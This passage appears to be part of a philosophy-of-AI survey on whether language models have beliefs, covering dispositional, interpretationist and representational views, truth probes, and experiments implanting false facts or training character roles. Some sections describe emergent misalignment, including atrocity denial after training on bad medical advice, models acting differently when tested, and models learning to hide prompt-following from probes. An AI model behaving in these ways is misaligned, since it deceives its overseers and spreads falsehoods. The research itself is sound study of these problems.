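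In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to avoid buying them, to feel revulsion at the sight of them, and so on, regardless of what brain or circuitry produces this pattern. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would say that an alien with all the same dispositions had that belief, even if its internal make-up were completely different. He compares beliefs to personality traits, because an extravert is someone who acts and feels in certain ways, whatever the neural cause.

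Because feelings are part of the pattern, a system without conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer. Schwitzgebel expects that people will not agree on whether AI systems are conscious, so he proposes a second notion, belief*, that leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that P if, roughly:

- it consistently says P when asked;
- it often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
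- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows from P;
- it draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it will write;
- it keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence against P.

By this standard, the models of early 2025 believed* that Paris is the capital of France but fell short of belief* on many other questions. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows why a single correct answer isn't enough for belief*.

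Schwitzgebel predicts that robots will make it hard to keep the asterisk. If someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is away, and the robot goes back to the old drawer, people will naturally say the robot thought the pills were there, and he suspects that this will eventually be what "believe" means.

Fictionalists, such as Mallory (2023) in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treat talk about a chatbot's beliefs as make-believe. People can say what a chatbot thinks, much as they say what Sherlock Holmes thinks, without supposing that anyone really thinks it. This account fits companion chatbots and games well. It fits less naturally when someone asks about a drug dose and acts on the answer, because that person wants a fact about the real world. Mallory connects chatbots with the study of scientific instruments, which suggests the reply that we can learn from a thermometer without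 supposing that it believes anything.

Others deny that models have beliefs, some because they think belief requires something models lack, such as consciousness or a mind. A more radical view, associated with Patricia and Paul Churchland, is that "belief" is a crude everyday category that science should replace even for people. Chalmers suspects that the dispute is partly verbal, because there are several related notions of belief and a model might satisfy some but not others.

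### Goldstein and Levinstein's open verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions that existing theories place on belief. Their argument can be put like this:

1. A system has beliefs and desires only if it has internal representations and robust dispositions to act.
2. Language models have internal representations of the world.
3. The evidence doesn't settle whether they have robust dispositions to act.
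4. So it doesn't settle whether they have beliefs and desires.

Not everyone will accept the first premise. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have thoughts about the weather but can't move or act. If such creatures are possible, a believer needs no disposition to act. However, their inability to act explains why they don't act on their beliefs, as paralysis does for a person. If a model produces text all day and that text shows no consistent view of the world, an inability to act can't explain the inconsistency.

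Most of their evidence for the second premise comes from probes and interventions like those used on Othello-GPT. For the third, they mention games in which one player proposes a split of a sum of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. They find stronger evidence in coding agents, which break a large task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug.

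Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons for doubt. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and a model's behaviour reflects a mixture of pretraining, post-training and instructions that may not add up to a coherent set of aims. The first two seem fairly weak objections to belief. An employee who works towards someone else's goals still has beliefs, and so does a person with severe amnesia.

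They think instability may be the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model reverse its answer, it is hard to say what it believed. One reply is that each session produces a different agent, so the agent in a chess session wants to win, while the agent in a poetry session has no interest in chess. This makes the agent's identity depend on the conversation, and it doesn't help when a model contradicts itself within a single conversation. Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which explains its varied answers and means it sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency.

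### From answering questions to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that none of this theory is necessary. They start from what anyone can observe:

1. ChatGPT reliably and correctly answers questions on many topics.
2. Anything that does this knows things about those topics.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

Similar steps lead from answering to action, then to intention, and then to goals and reasoning. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat the steps as reasonable inferences from evidence, like concluding that a man standing over a corpse with a knife is the murderer. They don't claim that having a belief consists in answering a question. Examples like Blockhead, which converses by looking up stored replies, show that such evidence can mislead, but not that it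 does in ChatGPT's case.

A sceptic can reject the first premise by saying that ChatGPT only seems to answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and they would put the success rate at well over 99 per cent. Someone who talks to a tree soon notices that it isn't answering. Even ELIZA, a 1960s program that produced canned replies, fooled people only briefly. One executive who unknowingly chatted with it wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

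But that record comes from a world in which almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so fluent conversation was a reliable sign of a mind. Language models learn from human conversation to produce more of it, so they would converse fluently whether or not they had minds. Our past success is therefore much weaker evidence about them than about trees or dogs.

One can also accept that ChatGPT answers questions while denying that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever object that its correct answers would then look like flukes, and we would have no reason to rely on the next one. But a pocket calculator's answers aren't flukes, and we can explain and rely on them without concluding that it knows arithmetic. We can infer knowledge from a student's answers because we already take students to be capable of knowledge.

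Cappelen and Dever also sketch how a model might form beliefs. They suggest that a model believes something because its training has inclined it to say it, whereas people normally say something because they believe it. They compare this inclination to our sense that a sentence is grammatical, which also comes from long exposure to language and which we treat as evidence. The comparison is ingenious, but the account leaves little room for a difference between what a model is inclined to say and what it believes, and both lying and acting depend on that difference.

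### The charge of anthropomorphism

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better models become at imitating human language, the more readily we see them as human. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. His remedy is to keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. As an argument about belief, the warning comes to this:

1. People tend to see a mind behind humanlike language, whether or not there is one.
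2. Developers build language models to produce humanlike language.
3. So our inclination to say that a model believes something is poor evidence that it does.

This is a good argument about our evidence, but it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. Shanahan goes further and argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. That inference has the same problem as the argument from the training objective, since tracking the truth could be a means of predicting text.

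The opposite error is anthropodenial. Cappelen and Dever point out that an alien with perfect recall might deny that humans have minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views contain anthropomorphic assumptions.

The charge is strongest against arguments that rely on how a conversation strikes us, such as Cappelen and Dever's. It is much weaker against evidence from inside the network, because what happens when researchers change an activation doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a chatbot.

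### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a state that marks statements as true or false. We can't find out what a model believes by offering it bets, as economists do with people, because it can't collect its winnings and may not want them. On the other hand, we can see and alter every activation. They give four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

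- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Its verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

If a state gives degrees of confidence, coherence includes the rule

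P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.7 for "Paris is not in France". It would look accurate if researchers tested it only on sentences without "not", but the two readings add up to 1.6 instead of 1. Probes in one early study had a similar weakness. The table shows this invented case and three others.

| What the state does | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gives high readings to true statements and to their negations | Accuracy, on statements without "not" | Coherence |
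| Tracks what would be true if Aristotle's physics were correct | Coherence | Accuracy |
| Marks truths about cities in one direction and truths about plants in another | Accuracy, within each subject | Uniformity |
| Tracks truth, but changing it never affects the output | Accuracy, coherence and uniformity | Use |

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to 1. But coherence alone can't identify beliefs, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks the truth. Testing accuracy doesn't distinguish these two states either if the test contains only well-known facts.

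Uniformity is the most debatable of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. If researchers could read a state in the same way everywhere, they could use it to find out what a model thinks about questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and still, in some sense, have beliefs.

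To illustrate use, they imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. For grammatical number, changing "singular" to "plural" should simply change the verb. The test is harder to apply to beliefs, because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. A dishonest adviser can use the same true beliefs to deceive that an honest one uses to inform, so researchers need some idea of the model's aims before they can predict what a changed belief will do.

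The standards apply at a single moment. We also expect people's beliefs to be fairly stable over time, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this of models. The usual rule for probabilities is that someone who learns E should move to the probability they previously gave A on the assumption of E:

new P(A) = old P(A | E)

Within a conversation, we could hold a model to something like this rule, but the sentence that supplies E may also change the model's task or the character it is playing.

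### Looking inside and watching behaviour

Chalmers's programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, including its beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Researchers would have to find the whole proposition and not just the active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both involved in the thought that one must not kill humans. They would also have to find the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might want one to happen.

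His long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He avoids disputes over whether AI systems have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

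Present methods are far from producing such a log. Researchers have edited a network so that its output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and tells visitors to fly there. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited network does not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the new "belief" does not carry over to obvious consequences. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, not whole propositions. One promising method builds on binding vectors to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from activations, but it works only for kinds of statement researchers chose beforehand, and it doesn't reveal goals.

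*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that such methods can't identify beliefs without help. Its main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. During the trial, the acceptance guides what the lawyer says, fits with other claims and supports conclusions, so it could meet much the same standards as a belief. The difference shows when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and hold across situations, while acceptances depend on what is at stake.

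Friedman and Duede compare interpretability to trying to understand flight by studying a single feather. Someone who had only an ostrich feather would not even discover that flight exists. We have to see what birds do before we can ask how feathers help. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools, how much of the conversation the model can see, and its training and standing instructions.

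This objection is sound against anyone who attributes a belief to a model on the basis of one probe and one set of sentences. It is weaker against Chalmers, whose programme draws on a system's inputs, outputs and surroundings as well as its activations, and against Herrmann and Levinstein, whose standard of use already involves behaviour. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural evidence alone has a similar weakness. A model may act differently when it detects that someone is testing it, and then more observation of the same kind won't reveal what it believes.

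The two approaches can be combined. Researchers could tell a model to assume, for an exercise, that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and then ask whether a real lorry should cross. If the internal state that marks the claim as true persists only during the exercise, it looks like acceptance. Cappelen and Dever would consider the internal part of this experiment optional, since they hold that finding a state inside the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. Friedman and Duede, however, expect such work to be part of the answer.

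### Candidates for the believer

If there are beliefs, something must have them. The obvious candidate is the model itself, meaning the network with its weights, but it serves a huge number of conversations at once, and what it writes in one may contradict what it writes in another. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a single machine handles many users and different machines may handle successive replies in one conversation. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) thinks that the search for a physical location will fail.

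In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity, which he calls a thread, tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* reports that he compares it to an online shopping cart. Computers in several places may maintain the cart, but it is a real thing that keeps its contents and that a shopper can use. Chalmers also compares threads to the employees in the television series *Severance*, where a medical procedure separates memories of work from memories of home, so that one body seems to house two people. Similarly, one network could support many threads, each with its own memory.

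Chalmers says that threads have at least quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P, whether or not it really does. The term is useful for predicting what a chatbot will do, but Congdon objects that philosophy must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

The remaining candidate for having beliefs is a character. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing chatbots as engaged in role play. On their account, the network produces what a character would say, and we can use ordinary words such as "believes" for the character without applying them to the network. The network keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

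Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed a related idea in 2026, the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to produce many characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Because the same assistant character appears in millions of conversations, it has a better claim to stable beliefs than a role that lasts for only one. The persona selection model leaves open whether the network has any views or aims beyond those of its characters.

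### A model playing Aristotle

If a user asks a chatbot to speak as Aristotle, and it writes that the earth stands still at the centre of the cosmos, does anything in this exchange believe that claim?

The weights are a poor candidate for the believer, because they may be playing Aristotle for one user and Copernicus for another at the same time. If being inclined to say something were enough for belief, the weights would believe both that the earth moves and that it doesn't. Cappelen and Dever could count only what a model is inclined to say when it speaks for itself, but then we would have to know what "itself" refers to before we could say what the model believes. Representationalists could instead look for a state that marks "the earth moves" as true in both conversations and that the network uses in both, perhaps to work out which modern ideas Aristotle must not mention. Finding one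 would be good evidence that the network has a view of its own, separate from what either character says.

If the thread is the believer, we have to interpret the whole conversation, including how it would have gone if the user had said something different. Suppose the user stops the role-play and asks when Mars will next be closest to the earth, and the thread answers in terms of two planets orbiting the sun. The best interpretation is then that the thread believed all along that the earth moves and was only acting. But a company might instruct its chatbot to be Aristotle and never to leave the role. If the thread stayed in the role even when a correct answer mattered to the user, an interpretationist would have much less reason to call this acting.

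When a model playing Aristotle says that the earth stands still, the most familiar description is that the assistant character is like an actor who knows that the earth moves. This assumes that the assistant is still present during the performance, but the role-play account allows that Aristotle has replaced it. The text may contain evidence either way. If Aristotle refuses to explain how to brew a poison, for reasons an ancient Greek would have found puzzling, the assistant's commitments are still shaping the text.

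The character Aristotle believes that the earth stands still in the same sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. Ascribing this belief predicts the character's next lines very well, so an interpretationist who cared only about predicting those lines would have to take it seriously. But it doesn't predict the refusal about poison or the answer about Mars, so the actor interpretation explains more.

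Given a dialogue in which Aristotle speaks next, a base model continues with what Aristotle would probably say. It has no trained assistant character that could be playing Aristotle, and unless the text mentions a performance, nobody in the text is pretending either. This leaves only what Aristotle believes and what the network itself represents as true. Only an experiment on the network's activations could show whether it represents the earth as moving while it writes that the earth stands still.

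## Evidence for and against beliefs in models

Since 2022, researchers have built probes to detect from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. More recently, they have tried to give models false beliefs, to see how deeply the models hold them.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 labelled statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). Each probe received only the model's activation at the end of each statement and learned to output near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about animals or cities. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights in *Still No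 Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes were right 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements, x⁺ and x⁻, where the second negates the first, as in "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the network represents one as true, it should represent the other as false, so the probe's two outputs should add up to 1. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

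consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2. The first loss is 0.01 and the second 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The second loss is needed to penalise a probe that outputs 0.5 for every sentence, which is perfectly consistent but has a total loss of 0.25. Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80 per cent, slightly better than the models' own answers. This raised the hope of catching a model that represents a statement as true while writing that it is false. However, accuracy was only 62 per cent on GPT-J, the one model in their study that processes text from left to right as chatbots do.

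### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested probes of the first kind on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the fourth-to-last layer.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
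|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Companies | 77% | 46% | 63% |

A score of 37 per cent means that the probes often labelled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The extra training included the original version of every test sentence, as well as negated sentences about the other subject, yet it raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

The method without labels did no better. Its probes reached losses of 0.013 or less, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. Accuracy can't fall below 50 per cent, because the method leaves open which end of the scale means "true". At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for their negations, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to minimize both losses. Burns and colleagues had tried to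 prevent this by rescaling the two groups of activations separately, but that didn't work on these sentences.

### Correlates of truth

More varied training sentences might solve the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general argument:

1. To train or test a probe with labels, researchers need statements whose truth they can establish.
2. Such statements tend to have other things in common. The true ones are also widely believed, easy to check and acceptable to say.
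3. A probe that detects one of these other properties would do about as well as one that detects truth.
4. So high accuracy doesn't show that the probe detects truth.

Adding popular misconceptions would separate truth from popular opinion, but not from expert opinion, because researchers rely on experts to identify the misconceptions. Nobody can uncontroversially label "We are morally responsible for our choices" true or false, and contested questions like this are the ones on which we would most like to know what a model believes.

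The method of Burns and colleagues avoids labels, but a probe for majority opinion could pass its consistency test just as well. More generally, for any statement x and any property F,

P(x is true and has F) + P(x is false or lacks F) = 1

A probe can therefore pass a consistency test while detecting a mixture of truth and something else. A given probe may still have found the truth, but accuracy and consistency can't establish that it has, so it also matters whether the model uses what the probe detects. Kenneth Li and colleagues provided some evidence of such use in 2023, when they found that pushing a model's activations along a truth direction made its answers more truthful.

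### Is there a single truth direction?

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that truth is a direction in activation space. They selected activations that affected the model's output, and their linear probes carried over to new topics and sentence structures. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained why probes can still fail on negations. They found two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". In simplified form, a probe that mixes them computes

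reading = a × truth + b × truth × form

Here truth is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and form is 1 for sentences without "not" and −1 for sentences with it. If the training sentences never contain "not", form is always 1, so the probe can't learn to separate truth from form. With a = 1 and b = 2, a true sentence gets a reading of 3 without "not" but −1 with it, so the probe classifies the true sentence with "not" as false.

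The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion weights and scored each by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained at layers 4 to 10 on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated statements accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more.

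This can't be the whole explanation of the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann read from the last layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to the models instead of the probes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on sentences without "not" and tested them on the negations, for six topics. The probes failed on all six in the smallest Llama-2 model, succeeded on four in a newer model with 8 billion weights, and succeeded on all six in the post-trained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold, but the trend is plausible. They also trained probes on a network with random weights, and these scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained network. The probes were therefore detecting something that the model had learned.

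Even in models that handle "not", truth directions don't carry over to every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82 on new ones, while a probe trained on sentences with two cities, which a model can solve without really counting, scored only 0.57. So the activations contained information about whether the longer sentences were true, but along a different direction. Truth was also much harder to detect for sums with two or three operations than for sums with one. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions themselves, so in some cases the models may not have made a correct judgement for a probe to find.

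Wording also affects how well probes can read truth from a model. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement, the best direction for reading its truth was almost at right angles to the best direction without the question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes to the text make truth harder to read, across several kinds of probe and several model families. According to *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes work fairly well on short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a closing sentence that asks the model to think about truth and lies improves the results considerably.

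These results don't fit the standard of uniformity well, though a model that tracks truth piecemeal may still have beliefs. The more immediate, practical problem is that when a probe gives an unexpected reading in a new setting, researchers can't easily tell whether the model has an unexpected belief or the probe has stopped working.

### Implanting false facts

Researchers can avoid part of the problem with correlates by choosing the belief themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They compared three methods:

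- **Prompting.** A persuasive prompt tells the model that the fact is true.
- **Direct editing.** An algorithm changes selected weights to replace one association with another, as in the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
- **Training on invented documents.** Another model writes 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the fact is true. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model on all of them.

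They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. They tested generality with tasks that depend on the implanted fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against it over four turns. Third, they used probes to compare the model's activations for implanted facts with those for things it already knew.

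Direct editing did badly on all the tasks. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the prompted model often gave up the claim under pressure. Training on documents produced beliefs that mostly survived this pressure, and some models tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented documents. In a test on another model, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the beliefs. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that people commonly recommend 350 degrees but still settled on 450.

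Plausibility made a large difference. The table shows how well the document-based method worked for four kinds of fact. The last column gives the results of a stricter test, in which the researchers trained a probe to find any direction that would separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly held | Found none |
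| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a rival tour | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Usually found |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Usually found |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An account of belief based on dispositions fits this case well, because the model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the law but lacks others.

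The strict probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues point out that the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the false facts as true in both the trained and the prompted models, even though the prompted model gave up the claims easily. One explanation is that truth probes respond to what the context supports. Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it.

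Robustness is also a slightly odd measure of belief, since a believer should yield to strong evidence. Someone who maintains the 450-degree claim against every good argument is stubborn, but no more of a believer than someone who reconsiders. The measure makes most sense as a comparison with the robustness of the same model's real knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of training. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt, and then put a new fact in that part. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.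 The new beliefs still gave way under pressure more easily than beliefs produced by training on each fact separately.

A model trained this way might only have learned to hide that it is following the prompt. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it pushes the model towards. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as for true facts. This is some evidence against mere pretence, though a network could mark a claim as false without becoming more likely to say so. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it also made them less trustworthy, because it trained the model on what the scores measure.

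This state is closer to a lawyer's acceptance of a client's innocence than to an ordinary belief. The model treats a claim as true when it appears in a particular part of the prompt, whatever the evidence, and presumably stops doing so when the claim is removed.

### Playing a historical character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied what happens to truth readings when a model plays someone from the past. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and compared them with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

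They got Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters in several ways. Some versions received only a prompt that described the character or a list of biographical facts. Another was fine-tuned on 300 answers in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers in character over its usual ones, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself.

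For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. After they trained the model on bad medical advice, 6 per cent of its answers to open questions were misaligned, up from none.

Their truth probes learned from 800 true and 800 false statements. After training had changed a model's weights, they trained a new probe on it, because the truth direction can move. They put all readings on a common scale:

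calibrated reading = (reading − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. If training moves a statement from 0.20 to 0.25, its shift is 0.05.

They also tested the model's behaviour. In one test, they wrote the false claim into the model's side of a conversation and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

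| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but it rarely stood by the character's false beliefs. It often withdrew them while staying in character, so it hadn't simply dropped the role. It also didn't back down from everything, because 65 per cent of the time it defended claims that both the character and modern science accept. If Aristotle is like the characters in this study, a model lightly trained to play him probably still represents the earth as moving.

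Open Character Training had a deeper effect, as the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. It was still selective, defending only 13.5 per cent of the false claims that the character would have rejected. A smaller model given the same training, Qwen 3 8B, defended the character's false beliefs 42 per cent of the time, and the shift was 0.09.

The misaligned model defended falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56 per cent against 35 per cent). Although its training data was about medicine, the largest shifts were for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them. A version of another model trained on insecure code showed the same pattern. The difference between character training and misalignment training remained when both used the same amount of data.

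The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The first two concern the characters' false beliefs. In the third, the shift of 0.28 is for statements about atrocities, while the percentages come from 390 statements in 13 categories, some of them neutral. The paper also gives 0.124 both as the shift from Open Character Training and as the difference between two shifts at an earlier layer. The order of the three shifts is better supported than the exact differences between them.

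### Why probes and behaviour come apart

Open Character Training made the model defend false claims slightly more often than misalignment training did, but shifted the probe's output less than half as much. One likely reason is that Open Character Training directly rewarded answers in character. A model can learn to defend what Darwin would say without changing how it represents the facts. For some categories of statement, the misaligned model also behaved as if it believed a falsehood, while the probe's output hardly changed.

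The probe may also be at fault. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it, and their results give some reason to take this seriously. The characters' false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43 after fine-tuning, an increase of only 0.05, so they apparently averaged about 0.38 before fine-tuning, well above the average false statement. The original model had been trained on many texts that treated the aether as real, but it presumably didn't half-believe in the aether.

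Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the direction separating what a character would accept from what it would reject is almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The probe is therefore not just measuring what the character would say. It could still be measuring how plausible a statement is in general, which could raise the reading whichever character is speaking.

The two kinds of evidence agree to some extent. Among the fine-tuned characters, the model defended about 7 per cent of statements with a probe reading one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but positive for 14 of the 15 characters. An intervention would be a more direct test. If researchers pushed the activation for a false claim back towards "false" and the misaligned model stopped defending the claim, that would be good evidence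 that the model had been relying on that state as a belief.

### Belief-guided action

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires a system's beliefs to guide its actions. They don't claim that models are conscious.

In a typical case, a prompt says that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. The model reasons in writing before it gives a final answer. At each step, the researchers copy an activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, they count Paris as present in that activation. They define

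dominance of Paris = share of activations from which the model produces "Paris"

and subtract the dominance of New York. The result is positive if Paris is ahead. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the median was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question and −0.35 when it also asserted that the capital was New York. Attributing the claim to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave −0.40 and attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post gave −0.22, so the model took account of how reliable the source was.

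To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers took an activation that contained the losing option and added it at intervals during the reasoning. This raised the losing option's final-answer score relative to the other option's between 67 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The answer itself changed in some cases, even when the researchers kept the written reasoning the same. Adding unrelated activations had no similar effect.

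This is fairly good evidence that the states help to produce the answer, but it does not establish that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that arises in response to the input and guides the model, whether or not the model holds it to be true. By this definition, the thought of New York can count as a belief even while the model rejects it. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions, but the average still measures how prominent an idea is rather than whether the model accepts it.

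They found that the figure was −0.49 when the prompt told Gemma to treat the user's claims as authoritative, and −0.01 when it told Gemma to trust its own knowledge. A person given the first instruction might agree to answer "New York" but would not change their mind about France. The measure seems to follow the answer the model is preparing to give, which could reflect an intention or an acceptance as much as a belief.

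### Degrees of belief and calibration

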